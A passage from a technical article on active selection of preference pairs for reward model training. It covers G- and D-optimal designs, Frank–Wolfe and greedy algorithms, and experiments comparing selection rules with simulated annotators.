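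Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the better response in every pair leads by 0.5 in reward, so that it wins 62% of the time. Both designs label the common pairs enough to order them correctly almost every time. The G-optimal design, which splits the labels evenly, also gets the odd pair right. Uniform sampling labels the odd pair about once, often not at all, and gets it wrong about 42% of the time. Expected accuracy is 99.96% with uniform sampling and nearly 100% with the G-optimal design. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, that difference is less than one pair, even though the variance ratio is 500.

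The design can also lower accuracy. If the common pairs have a gap of only 0.05, a thousand labels give a 79% chance of ordering their responses correctly under uniform sampling. The chance falls to 71% under the even split, because half the labels go to other pairs.

Whether this counts against the design depends on what the odd pair stands for. If it represents a rare medical question where a bad answer could hurt someone, its error may matter more than its share of the pool suggests. Scheid and colleagues and Das and colleagues bound the largest regret over all prompts, so their theorems do not discount a prompt for being rare. Average accuracy cannot confirm or refute such a guarantee. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* also minimises the largest error over its lists, and leaves the average error to future work.

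### A proof that uniform sampling can fail

Das and colleagues prove that uniform sampling can leave regret that does not shrink towards zero. Their pool has N prompts with two responses each. All but one have z = (1, 0), and the last has z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights point in the direction (1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better for every prompt, by the same amount. A learner that never sees the last prompt can only learn that the first feature is good. It then picks the wrong response to the last prompt, because the better response there scores lower on that feature.

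The proof requires that uniform sampling misses the last prompt and that every label favours the better response. It makes the second event likely by setting the reward gap to log(N − 1). With 1,000 prompts, the gap is 6.9 and the better response wins 99.9% of the time. After 50 labels, the probability that both events have happened is about 90%, and in that case the largest regret is 6.9. A G-optimal design would have assigned 25 of the 50 labels to the last prompt.

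The theorem is about budgets much smaller than the number of prompts. With 3,000 labels, uniform sampling has a 95% chance of sampling the last prompt at least once. The regret of 6.9 occurs on one prompt in a thousand, so the average regret over prompts is 0.007. The result shows that uniform sampling has no worst-case guarantee at small budgets, but gives no reason to expect a loss on average.

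### When the average improves too

In these examples, all the feature differences have the same length. When lengths vary, a G-optimal design can also improve the average. The simplest case has a single feature.

Suppose 99 pairs differ by 1 and one pair differs by 10. Every label measures the same weight, so there is no trade-off between directions, and the G-optimal design puts all its labels on the pair that differs by 10. V is then 100, compared with 1.99 under uniform sampling, where it is the average of z². The design therefore reduces the variance of every prediction by a factor of about 50, and the average and maximum variance fall by that same factor.

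The factor of 50 relies on the labels being close to 50/50, and a long feature difference tends to make its label predictable. With a weight of 0.1, the long pair has a reward gap of 1, and the design still needs 44 times fewer labels than uniform sampling. With a weight of 0.5, the gap is 5 and that factor drops to 2.8. With a weight of 1, the gap is 10, labels on the long pair carry almost no information, and the same design needs 43 times as many labels as uniform sampling. Using H with a reasonable guess at θ avoids this problem, because p(1 − p) then discounts the long pair.

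With more features, the average improves under the G-optimal design whenever some pairs in the pool have a variance below d/n. The pairs with a variance of exactly d/n lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid, centred at zero, that contains the whole pool. In the 999:1 pool, every pair is on the surface. In a pool with many short differences, most pairs are inside the ellipsoid, so their predictions improve without extra queries.

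There is a limit to how much the average can improve under any design. Let g/n be the largest prediction variance under uniform sampling, so that g/d is the worst-case variance ratio. Rescale the features so that the pool's covariance is the identity matrix, which leaves all prediction variances unchanged. The average variance over the pool, times n, is then tr(V⁻¹), and for any positive definite matrix

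tr(V⁻¹) ≥ d²/tr(V).

In the rescaled features, tr(V) is a weighted average of zᵀz over the labelled pairs. Since zᵀz is n times the pair's variance under uniform sampling, tr(V) is at most g. The average variance is therefore at least d²/(gn), compared with d/n under uniform sampling. So no design can reduce the average variance by more than a factor of g/d, which is the factor by which the G-optimal design reduces the worst-case variance.

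This limit can be quite tight. If 660,000 feature differences come from a normal distribution with 100 features, g is about 181. The G-optimal design then improves the worst-case variance by a factor of 1.8 and the error by 1.3, and no design can save more than 45% of the labels on average. With 4,096 features, the squared lengths of the rescaled differences vary much less relative to their average, so the worst-case variance improves by a factor of about 1.11 and the error by 1.05, and the average saving is at most 10%. These figures are the same for every normal distribution, however strongly its features are correlated. A large gain requires differences that are not normally distributed, for example because the data contain rare clusters of prompts or a few extreme responses.

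### Reading the published constants

A ratio of variances doesn't measure how large the errors are, and the published bounds are too loose to give a useful estimate. With 4,096 features, Scheid and colleagues' theorem applies only when there are at least 16.8 million labels. At that minimum, their upper bound on the regret is about 93, even though the regret cannot exceed 2. The bound falls below 2 at about 68 billion labels.

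Regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a factor of nearly 18,000 between the constants in the upper and lower bounds becomes a factor of about 320 million in the number of labels needed for a given regret. In the pool of 660,000 pairs with 100 features, a design can improve on uniform sampling by a factor of at most 6,600. The theorems therefore cannot be used to estimate how much labelling a design would save on such a pool.

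Zhao and Jun rely on a version of Jun and colleagues' bound for fixed designs that has narrower intervals, with a constant of 2.4 in place of 3.5, but a stricter condition. The squared standard error of every labelled pair must be at most

1/(64(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ))),

where m is the number of distinct labelled pairs. With 100 features, 5,000 distinct pairs and 95% confidence, even a G-optimal design meets this condition only after 4.9 million labels, compared with 45,000 for the original version. Here a design has a concrete advantage over uniform sampling, because the condition concerns the largest variance. In a pool where g/d is 10, uniform sampling would need about 49 million labels once it had drawn the pair with the largest variance.

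The upper and lower bounds of Chaudhuri and colleagues are closer together because their leading terms match, including the constants. But a correction multiplies the leading term by 1 + ε, where ε is of order n^(−1/6) times a logarithmic factor and a constant that grows at least as fast as √d. With d = 100 features and n = 20,000 labels, ε is about 7 if the unspecified constants are 1. Halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as many labels. Their trace is a good criterion for comparing designs, but the theorem does not guarantee the predicted error at this sample size.

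### What the minimax lower bound implies

Scheid and colleagues call their design optimal in the worst case. They support this claim with a minimax lower bound, which shows that for every method, including optimal designs and uniform sampling, there is some pool and some θ on which its regret is at least of order d/√n.

The proof of the lower bound uses a pool consisting of the corners of a cube. Two random corners differ in about half their coordinates, so under uniform sampling V is proportional to the identity matrix. The largest variance is 2d/n, for pairs of opposite corners, compared with d/n for the G-optimal design. Uniform sampling is therefore within a factor of √2 of the best error bound on this pool.

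The two methods differ in their upper bounds. The G-optimal design achieves the d/√n rate on every pool, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas uniform sampling can do far worse on a pool like the 999:1 example. An ordinary pool lies somewhere between the cube and that example, and the lower bound does not determine where. Uniform sampling may be nearly optimal on an ordinary pool. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* notes that uniform sampling is known to compete well if the features cover the space almost evenly.

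### What to measure in a pool

Before buying any labels, a developer can estimate how much a better design could help on a given pool, and the most useful number for this is the largest leverage. Multiplying it by L/d gives the exact worst-case variance ratio, which by the argument above also limits the average saving. If the result is 1.5, no design based on V can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a third on either measure.

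If the ratio is large, the pairs with the highest leverage are worth inspecting. They may come from a rare but important kind of question, or contain broken outputs such as a response in the wrong language. If only one pair has a component in some direction, a G-optimal design gives that pair exactly 1/d of the budget. With d = 100 features and 20,000 labels, annotators would judge that pair 200 times.

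The eigenvalues of the pool's covariance don't determine the worst-case ratio. Suppose half the pairs in a pool have z = (√0.999, √0.001) and half have z = (√0.999, −√0.001). The eigenvalues are 0.999 and 0.001, the same as in the 999:1 pool. But every pair carries a little information about the second feature, all the variances are 2/n, and uniform sampling is G-optimal. The worst-case ratio is therefore 1, compared with 500 in the 999:1 pool.

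Eigenvalues matter more when the fit includes a penalty r‖θ‖²/2 on the size of the weights, as it usually must with thousands of features. The relevant number of features is then the effective dimension,

Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + 4r/n),

where λⱼ are the eigenvalues and the 4 comes from H = V/4. A direction counts fully if its eigenvalue is well above 4r/n and hardly at all if it is well below. A pool with 4,096 features may have an effective dimension of 100, in which case uniform sampling's average variance is at most 100/n instead of 4,096/n. The penalty pulls the remaining weights towards zero, and extra labels in those directions help only if the true weights there are large enough to affect the ranking.

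Two further checks need some labels. After a pilot fit of θ, the developer can recompute the leverages with √(p(1 − p)) z in place of z, which would reveal a long pair with a predictable outcome. For the average, the developer can form H₀ from the pairs on which the reward model will be tested or used, then compare tr(H⁻¹H₀) for a proposed design with d.

The pilot labels also give a learning curve, which shows how held-out accuracy grows with the number of uniformly sampled labels. Halving every prediction variance has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. If doubling the uniform sample raises accuracy from 70% to 70.5%, a design that halves the variances should also add about half a point. In that case, most of the remaining error comes from noisy test labels or from features that cannot represent the preferences, and choosing different pairs does not correct either problem.

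## Computing a design over a large pool of pairs

The theorems about D-optimal designs assume that such a design can be computed. A pool of 10,000 prompts with ten responses each has 45 pairs per prompt, or 450,000 in total. Computing the prediction variance zᵀV⁻¹z for one pair takes about d² multiplications, so with 4,096 features, scoring every pair once takes about 7.5 trillion multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do that in about a second, but a design algorithm may need tens of thousands of passes over the pool.

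General-purpose software is slow for pools this large. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* used CVXPY, a standard convex optimisation package, which took 5 seconds for 100 lists and 50 seconds for 800. If the time kept growing in proportion to the pool size, 450,000 pairs would take about eight hours, and longer with more features.

### The Frank–Wolfe algorithm

In 1956, Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method that maximises a function by repeatedly moving towards the most promising corner of the allowed region. For designs, a corner puts all the labels on one pair. Moving towards a pair changes the log-determinant at a rate of zᵀV⁻¹z − d, as in the proof of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, so the most promising corner is the pair with the largest prediction variance. The algorithm is as follows:

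1. Start with a design whose V is invertible, such as equal shares for d pairs with linearly independent feature differences, and compute V⁻¹.
2. Find the pair with the largest prediction variance, g = zᵀV⁻¹z.
3. Stop if g is close enough to d.
4. Otherwise, multiply every share by 1 − γ and add γ to the share of that pair, with γ = (g − d)/(d(g − 1)).
5. Update V⁻¹ and return to step 2.

By the matrix determinant lemma, step 4 multiplies the determinant by (1 − γ)^(d−1) × (1 − γ + γg). Setting the derivative of the log-determinant to zero gives the formula for γ. *A Newton Frank-Wolfe Method for Constrained Self-Concordant Minimization* (2020) points out that D-optimal design therefore needs no numerical search for the step size.

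Inverting a matrix from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations, but step 5 needs only about d². With u = V⁻¹z, the new inverse is

(V⁻¹ − γuuᵀ/(1 − γ + γg)) / (1 − γ).

The same formula updates every other pair's variance. For a pair with feature difference y, yᵀV⁻¹y takes the place of V⁻¹ and (yᵀu)² takes the place of uuᵀ. A program that stores all the variances has to compute only yᵀu for each pair, which reduces a pass from 7.5 trillion multiplications to 1.8 billion. Rounding errors build up, so the program should recompute everything from time to time.

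The stopping rule also limits how far the determinant can fall below the optimum. Let V* be the covariance of the D-optimal design. The trace of V⁻¹V* is the average prediction variance over that design's labels, so it is at most g, and the eigenvalues of V⁻¹V* average at most g/d. Their geometric mean is one over the D-efficiency and cannot exceed their average, so the D-efficiency is at least d/g. Scheid and colleagues stop at g = √1.5 × d, or about 1.22d, which guarantees a D-efficiency of at least about 82%.

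### Three steps by hand

For the earlier pool of three pairs with feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), the optimal design gives half the labels to each of the first two pairs and none to the third.

With a third of the labels on each pair, V has 0.453 on the diagonal and 0.12 off it, and the prediction variances are 2.37, 2.37 and 1.26. The first two pairs tie for the largest variance, so we take the first. The step size is γ = 0.372/(2 × 1.372) = 0.136, which raises that pair's share of the labels from 33% to 42%.

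| Step | Pair that gains labels | Shares after the step | Largest variance | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.37 | 0.87 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 42%, 29%, 29% | 2.69 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 34%, 43%, 23% | 2.46 | 0.92 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 44%, 37%, 19% | 2.35 | 0.93 |

The determinant rises at every step, although the largest variance goes up at first. Progress is slow because each step only multiplies the third pair's share by 1 − γ, and γ shrinks as the design improves. It takes about 90 steps to bring the largest variance within 1% of its minimum.

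An away step fixes this by taking labels away from the labelled pair with the smallest variance. The algorithm uses an away step when that variance is further below d than the largest variance is above it. At the start, the smallest variance is 1.26, which is 0.74 below d = 2, and the largest is 2.37, which is 0.37 above, so the algorithm takes an away step. The best such step removes the third pair entirely, which gives the optimal design in a single step.

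### How many steps a large pool needs

Leonid Khachiyan analysed a method for D-optimal design that later turned out to be Frank–Wolfe with the best step size. Zhao and Freund (2020), in *Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization*, summarise his result as showing that the method needs essentially d²/ε steps to bring the log-determinant within ε of its maximum. A D-efficiency of 95% corresponds to ε = 0.05d, so reaching it takes about 20d steps, ignoring constants, or 2,000 steps for 100 features and 82,000 for 4,096. With stored variances, the 82,000 steps take about as much computation as 20 full scoring passes.

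The version with away steps converges faster. Corwin Atwood proposed it for designs in 1973, and later researchers saw in experiments that the remaining gap shrank by a roughly constant factor per step, but they could prove this only near the solution. Zhao (2023), in *New Analysis of An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers*, proved it from any valid starting design. Halving the tolerance therefore adds a fixed number of steps, whereas it doubles Khachiyan's bound on the number of steps. *A Newton Frank-Wolfe Method for Constrained Self-Concordant Minimization* tested a variant that also uses second derivatives on problems with 100 to 5,000 dimensions. The variant was slightly faster than the away-step method on small problems and much faster on large ones.

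Preference labelling rarely needs such precision, since a design with 95% D-efficiency requires only about 5% more labels than the optimum. Away steps are useful mainly because they can reduce a pair's share to exactly zero, which matters when shares are converted to label counts.

### From shares to whole labels

Rounding every non-zero count up adds at most one label per pair in the design, so the number of extra labels depends on how many pairs have a non-zero share when the algorithm stops. Each Frank–Wolfe step adds at most one new pair, so a design that starts with 100 pairs has at most 2,100 after 2,000 steps.

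Scheid and colleagues instead start from equal shares for the whole pool, and their algorithm has no away steps, so every pair keeps a positive share, however small. Rounding up then sends all 450,000 pairs to annotators at least once, even if the budget is 20,000. Their proof relies on these rounded-up counts. Starting from a small set of pairs avoids the problem.

A more careful rounding method stays within the label budget. *Approximation Algorithms for D-optimal Design* (2018) proves that when pairs may repeat, such a method achieves at least 1/e (37%) of the best possible value, and at least 1 − ε of it once the number of labels reaches (d − 1)/ε. The value is the d-th root of the determinant, as in D-efficiency. With 100 features, 1,980 labels guarantee 95% and 20,000 guarantee 99.5%. With 4,096 features, 20,000 labels guarantee only about 80%.

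### When a dataset has one label per pair

There is always a D-optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and 20,000 labels, annotators would judge each pair in such a design about four times or more on average. Repeating pairs works if different people judge each pair independently, as *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* assumes, but it works less well if the same person sees a pair again and remembers the first answer.

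A recorded dataset usually has one label for each pair. Counting that label four times would halve the width of the computed confidence region without adding any evidence. The design must therefore limit each pair's share to 1/n, where n is the number of labels.

With this limit, the optimal design has a cut-off in prediction variance. Pairs above it get one label each, pairs below it get none, and pairs exactly at it may get a fraction of a label. The largest variance can now be far above d. In the earlier 999:1 pool, a design with 100 labels can give the odd pair only one label, so that pair's variance is 100/n instead of 2/n.

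Frank–Wolfe still works after one change. The most promising corner is now the design that gives a share of 1/n to each of the n pairs with the largest variances, and every step moves part of the way towards that design. Zhao's convergence proof allows linear constraints on the shares, so it covers this case. The closed-form formula for γ no longer applies, because a step adds many pairs at once.

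### Greedy and exchange methods

Greedy selection repeatedly adds the pair that most increases the determinant, so it works with whole labels from the start. If the variances are stored, choosing 20,000 pairs from the 450,000 takes about as much computation as five full scoring passes at 4,096 features.

This method has a guarantee because the log-determinant is submodular, meaning that a pair adds less to it the more pairs are already in the set. If A is the total information so far, a new pair adds log(1 + zᵀA⁻¹z), which shrinks as A grows. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection on such functions achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* relies on this theorem for its greedy step.

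Greedy selection's 63% guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies to the gain in log-determinant. Suppose there are 100 features and the best set of labels multiplies every eigenvalue of the information matrix by 100. The log-determinant then rises by 460, and greedy selection is guaranteed a rise of only 291. That is equivalent to multiplying every eigenvalue by 18, a D-efficiency of 0.18 relative to the best set.

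Greedy selection usually does much better than this when pairs can repeat. Adding one label to n existing labels is a Frank–Wolfe step with γ fixed at 1/(n + 1), and the design approaches the D-optimal one as n grows. In the three-pair pool, starting with one label on each pair, the greedy rule alternates between the first two pairs and never selects the third again. After 100 labels, the D-efficiency is 0.997.

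An exchange algorithm starts with any n pairs and swaps one for another from the pool whenever this raises the determinant. Valerii Fedorov's version stops when no single swap helps. *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design* (2020) reports a proof by Madan, Singh, Tantipongpipat and Xie that the result is within a factor of 1 − ε of the best once the budget is at least d + d/ε. With d = 100 features, 2,100 labels are enough to reach 95% of the best. They gave a polynomial-time method with this guarantee only for the case where pairs can repeat, so it is less useful for recorded datasets. They also found that the same procedure can stop at arbitrarily bad designs under the A-criterion.

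Exchange is slow on a large pool. With 20,000 chosen pairs and 450,000 candidates, confirming that no swap helps requires checking 9 billion possible swaps. Exchange makes more sense for improving a greedy design, with each search limited to the candidates with the highest variances.

### Scoring a random part of the pool

If annotators rank several responses at once, even one pass over all the possible lists can be impossible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers from 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a randomised Frank–Wolfe algorithm called DopeWolfe. At each step, it scores only a random sample of lists and moves the design towards the best one.

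Scoring a list takes little compute because its variance is the sum of the variances of its pairs. For 100 answers, there are only 4,950 pairs, so the program computes each pair's variance once per step and adds up the relevant ones for each list. A list changes the matrix in several directions at once, so the program finds γ by a numerical search. Each trial in the search requires the determinant of a matrix with one row per pair in the list.

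The convergence proof is of little use for long lists. Its bound on the number of steps is multiplied by the number of lists divided by the sample size, which is about 170 million for ten-answer lists and samples of 100,000. Thekumparampil and colleagues attribute this to the proof's assumption that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the best list, and they saw no such slowdown in practice. This is plausible, since a sample of 100,000 almost certainly includes a list from the top 0.1%, which is often nearly as good as the best. But if only one list covers a rare direction, the sample will probably miss it. The stopping rule also loses its guarantee, because the largest variance in a sample may be far below the largest in the pool.

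With 161,700 possible three-answer lists and 100 features, 1,000 steps took 1,647 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The design typically converged after about 100 steps, or 165 seconds. For a pool of 450,000 response pairs with 100 features, sampling is unnecessary, because a full pass takes only 4.5 billion multiplications.

### Choosing a whole batch from one ranking

Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They give each candidate pair a weight of 1 if it is in the batch and 0 if not, and write the determinant of the Fisher information as a function of these weights. They linearize this function around the point where all the weights are 1, and select the pairs with the largest slopes. A pair's slope is proportional to p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the total information from labelling the whole pool. This is the pair's leverage, adjusted for how predictable its label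 is.

The method needs only one scoring pass, but it has no guarantee. Its linear approximation is accurate when the batch contains nearly all the pairs, whereas Shen and colleagues choose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random sample of 20,000. Their rule is equivalent to running Frank–Wolfe with one label per pair for a single full step, which ends at the first vertex.

Ranking pairs once also ignores how much their information overlaps. Suppose the labels so far contribute an information matrix equal to the identity, and the pool has 12 near-copies of z = (0, 2) and 10 near-copies of z = (1.5, 0). The next batch has 10 pairs. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pair, so we omit it.

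| Rule | Batch | Determinant afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest zᵀA⁻¹z, with A from past labels | Ten copies of (0, 2) | 41 |
| Steepest slope | Ten copies of (1.5, 0) | 23.5 |
| Greedy, updating A after each pick | Five of each | 257 |

The first rule takes ten copies of the longer difference, (0, 2), because each scores 4, compared with 2.25 for the others. The slope rule accounts for duplicates, but only those in the pool as a whole. The 12 copies of (0, 2) split the leverage of their direction, so each scores 1/12, while each of the ten copies of (1.5, 0) scores 1/10. The rule therefore fills the batch with copies of (1.5, 0). Shen and colleagues also propose a past-aware version that adds the information from earlier labels to the matrix. It discourages pairs that repeat earlier batches, but here it gives the same ranking.

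They also mention drawing pairs at random in proportion to their slopes. In this pool, each direction's leverages sum to 1, so the batch would contain five pairs of each kind on average, the same as the greedy batch.

The determinant penalises overlap because of how two pairs combine. Adding pairs y and z multiplies the determinant of A by

(1 + yᵀA⁻¹y)(1 + zᵀA⁻¹z) − (yᵀA⁻¹z)².

The last term is zero if the pairs measure unrelated directions and largest if they are copies of each other. With scores of 4 each, two unrelated pairs multiply the determinant by 25, while two copies multiply it by only 9. When scores are small, the penalty for copies almost disappears. With scores of 0.01 each, the factors are 1.0201 and 1.02. Near-duplicates are therefore most wasteful in early rounds and in large batches.

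Pools of language model responses contain many such near-duplicates. If one of ten responses to a prompt is very different from the others, the nine pairs that contain it all have similar, long feature differences. A single ranking may put all nine near the top. Greedy selection within the batch avoids this without waiting for labels, because updating the matrix requires only z and the predicted p. Limiting the number of pairs per prompt is even simpler, but it has no guarantee and misses duplicates across prompts.

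### Reducing the number of features

Cutting 4,096 features to 100 reduces the computation for a full scoring pass by a factor of about 1,700 and makes the guarantees for rounding and exchange apply at realistic budgets. Thekumparampil and colleagues reduce each question and answer embedding from 384 numbers to ten with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They then multiply each question number by each answer number to get 100 features.

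This step is a heuristic because the theorems take the reduced features as given. UMAP is non-linear, so a reward that is linear in the original features may not be linear in the new ones. Principal component analysis is linear, but it keeps only the directions in which the pool varies most. In the 999:1 pool, it would drop the second direction, which accounts for 0.1% of the variation, so the design would not prioritize labeling the odd pair. The developer can still fit the reward model with all the original features, but may have no labels for the rare direction.

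## Reward model experiments with simulated annotators

In practice a reward model is usually a neural network, and its features change during training. *ActiveDPO* criticises the linear assumption as too restrictive and uses the language model itself as the reward model when selecting pairs. A smaller change is to keep the linear theory and apply it to the network's last layer.

### Designing for the last layer

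A neural reward model passes an embedding of the prompt and response through several hidden layers, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. If F stands for the hidden layers, the reward is θᵀF(x, y). With F held still, this is the linear model again, with feature difference

z = F(x, y₁) − F(x, y₂).

Shen and colleagues borrow this approach from computer vision and repeat the following steps:

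1. Draw a fresh set of prompts and form a pool of pairs.
2. Run the responses through the current network to get z and the predicted win probability p for each pair.
3. Choose a batch using the Fisher information.
4. Collect the labels.
5. Retrain all the layers on every label so far.

The last hidden layer has 64 units, so the information matrix is 64 × 64 regardless of the language model's size. Retraining on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes on a GPU server.

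The last-layer method ignores the information a label gives about the hidden layers' weights. For the whole network, the counterpart of z is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, which has one entry for every weight. z contains only the entries for the final weights. Shen and colleagues conjecture that the method still works because a language model's embeddings are already close to linear features, so the hidden layers need little further training.

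### How learned features can mislead a design

A design is optimal only for the features used to compute it. Suppose a pool has three kinds of pair, with z = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and the two possible labels are about equally likely for every pair. The D-optimal design splits the labels equally between the first two kinds. Retraining the network then changes the three vectors to (1, 0), (0.95, 0.31) and (0, 1), respectively. The first two now point in nearly the same direction, so the design's D-efficiency drops from 1 to 0.31. The next batch can make up for this by including the third kind, which is a reason to prefer small batches.

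The problem is worse when the network has learned to ignore an attribute entirely. If few pairs in the first labeled set differ in politeness, the hidden layers may discard it. The polite and impolite versions of an answer then have z = 0 and a score of zero, so a D-optimal rule never selects them, and the network never receives the labels that would correct it. Uniform sampling would still pick such pairs as often as they occur in the pool. A network that starts from random weights is unlikely to ignore an attribute completely, but adding some random pairs to each batch is an easy safeguard.

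Hidden units can also be nearly redundant. If some pairs have z = (1, 1) and the rest have z = (1, 1.01), the D-optimal design gives half the labels to each kind to separate two weights whose individual values barely affect the reward. Shen and colleagues mention a Bayesian version that adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the information, so that such small differences have little influence on the design. The design then depends on the scale of each unit. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every reward unchanged but makes the unit's information 100 times larger relative to the added matrix.

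No experimental design can recover information that the embedding leaves out. Shen and colleagues list this as their main limitation and ask whether embeddings that capture human values well differ from those that are good for generating text.

### Eight selection rules compared

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules, including random sampling.

| Rule | Pairs it selects |
|---|---|
| D-opt | The batch with the largest determinant of the summed p(1 − p)zzᵀ |
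| Past-aware D-opt | The same, with the information from earlier labels added |
| det(XtX) | The batch with the largest determinant of the summed zzᵀ, ignoring p |
| Entropy (uncertainty sampling) | Pairs with p closest to one half |
| Maxdiff | Pairs with the largest predicted reward gap |
| Coreset | A small set that gives nearly the same fit as the full pool |
| BatchBALD | The batch expected to tell a Bayesian network most about its weights |
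| Random | Pairs drawn with equal probability |

The first experiment used a two-dimensional example in which each "response" is a point in the plane and the reward has two peaks. D-opt often compared many points with one shared anchor, much like the star-shaped designs that do well in tournaments. Entropy sampling followed contours of equal reward, and maxdiff compared extreme points with many others.

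The main experiment used responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. The training set had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts, which give 22,500 pairs, and kept a random 20,000 as the pool. Each rule then chose a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs. The determinant-based rules used the single-ranking approximation. An existing reward model supplied the labels. The trained network had three hidden layers of 64 units.

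Two measures assess how well the fitted reward agrees with the annotating model on 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each. Spearman's rank correlation compares their rankings of all 500 responses. The best-of-500 reward is the annotating model's score for the response that the fitted reward ranks first. This second measure is demanding because it depends on responses better than almost any in the training pool. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of ten responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 500 is 3.0 above it. Neither measure assesses how a language model would behave after training on the selected pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests this with DPO and similar methods.

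D-opt and past-aware D-opt performed best on both measures, with all three language models and on both datasets. Their results also varied less between the five random seeds, whereas the other rules were often unstable during training. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the number of hidden units made no significant difference. Shen and colleagues report learning curves but not the percentage of labels saved, so the experiment supports a ranking of the rules more than an estimate of the saving. Shen, Sun and Ton released the code and embeddings in the published version of the study, *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), so others can calculate the saving.

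Smaller batches improved both D-optimal rules but had no clear effect on the others. A small batch has less room for near-duplicates and lets the network update its features and predictions more often. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

The past-aware version did no better than the plain one, probably because the approximation scores each pair against the information from labelling the whole pool. When the pool has 20,000 pairs, one or two thousand earlier labels change that total only a little.

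### With and without the label variance

D-opt and det(XtX) differ only in the factor p(1 − p), so comparing them tests whether it helps to account for predictable labels. D-opt did better, and the two-dimensional example shows why. Moving from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) in that example raises the reward by about 8, so the better point wins more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that selects only for large feature differences will use many labels on comparisons whose outcomes are nearly certain.

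The factor's accuracy depends on the network's predictions, though. The connections between the hidden layers alone contain 8,192 weights, far more than the number of labels in the first batch, so the network can easily become overconfident. Suppose two pairs point in the same direction in feature space and have true reward gaps of 1 and 2. A label on the wider pair carries 2.1 times as much information. If the network overestimates all gaps by a factor of three, the formula instead gives the narrower pair a score 4.6 times as high. Overconfidence thus makes D-opt choose more near-ties, which brings it closer to uncertainty sampling. Since D-opt still beat both det(XtX) and entropy sampling, the predictions were apparently accurate enough to be useful.

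### Comparing responses to different prompts

The experiments also included cross-prompt comparisons, in which the annotator judges a response to one prompt against a response to a different prompt. The 5,000 responses in a round then form about 12.5 million pairs, from which the program again drew 20,000. In most cases, the reward model learned faster with these pairs than with same-prompt pairs under all eight rules. D-opt and past-aware D-opt remained the best, and entropy sampling improved the most.

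The large improvement for entropy sampling makes sense. Two responses to the same prompt often have similar rewards because they say nearly the same thing, while responses to different prompts can have similar rewards but very different features.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues theoretically for cross-prompt pairs. If rewards vary between prompts as well as within them, responses to different prompts have larger reward gaps on average, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. When rewards within a prompt are normal with variance 1, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average rewards also have variance 1, the annotator labels 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

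Accuracy can rise without a gain in information, however. In this example, the average of p(1 − p) falls from 0.18 to 0.15 because the outcomes are more predictable, so any gain in information must come from longer or more varied feature differences. Some of the extra length comes from features that describe only the prompt, which cancel in ordinary pairs. The developer can learn from their weights which prompts tend to get good answers, but these weights don't help rank answers to the same prompt.

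The simulated annotator may also make the task look easier than it is. A reward model fitted only to comparisons within prompts gets no direct information about how responses to different prompts compare, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards doesn't change the comparisons within that prompt. The model still scores every response, so it gives a consistent winner for every cross-prompt pair, whereas a person asked whether a good pancake recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of tenancy law may have no stable answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires a single reward scale shared by all prompts, and that a reward that changes abruptly from prompt to prompt would not transfer.

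### Which uncertainty estimates make selection worthwhile

The last-layer method computes its uncertainty from a formula. Other methods train or sample several reward models and look for pairs on which they disagree. In an early attempt with language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) trained an ensemble whose members started from different final layers, and found that active selection did no better than random sampling. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors. The paper suggests that training several language models may fix this, since members that share one pretrained model represent the text in much the same way.

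*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, maze navigation and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Each query showed two 50-step stretches of movement. The simulated annotator drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry model using the true reward, so it preferred the worse stretch about 5–15% of the time. Each method started with 8 labeled queries and chose 60 more, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000. The reward model had two hidden layers of 64 units.

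All five methods produce a collection of plausible reward models:

- The ensemble trains five separate networks.
- Dropout trains one network and switches off random units to get variants of it.
- The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights.
- Last-layer MCMC draws many versions of the final weights by random simulation and keeps the earlier layers fixed.
- PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik's own method, restricts the weights to a 200-dimensional subspace and updates a normal distribution there after each label.

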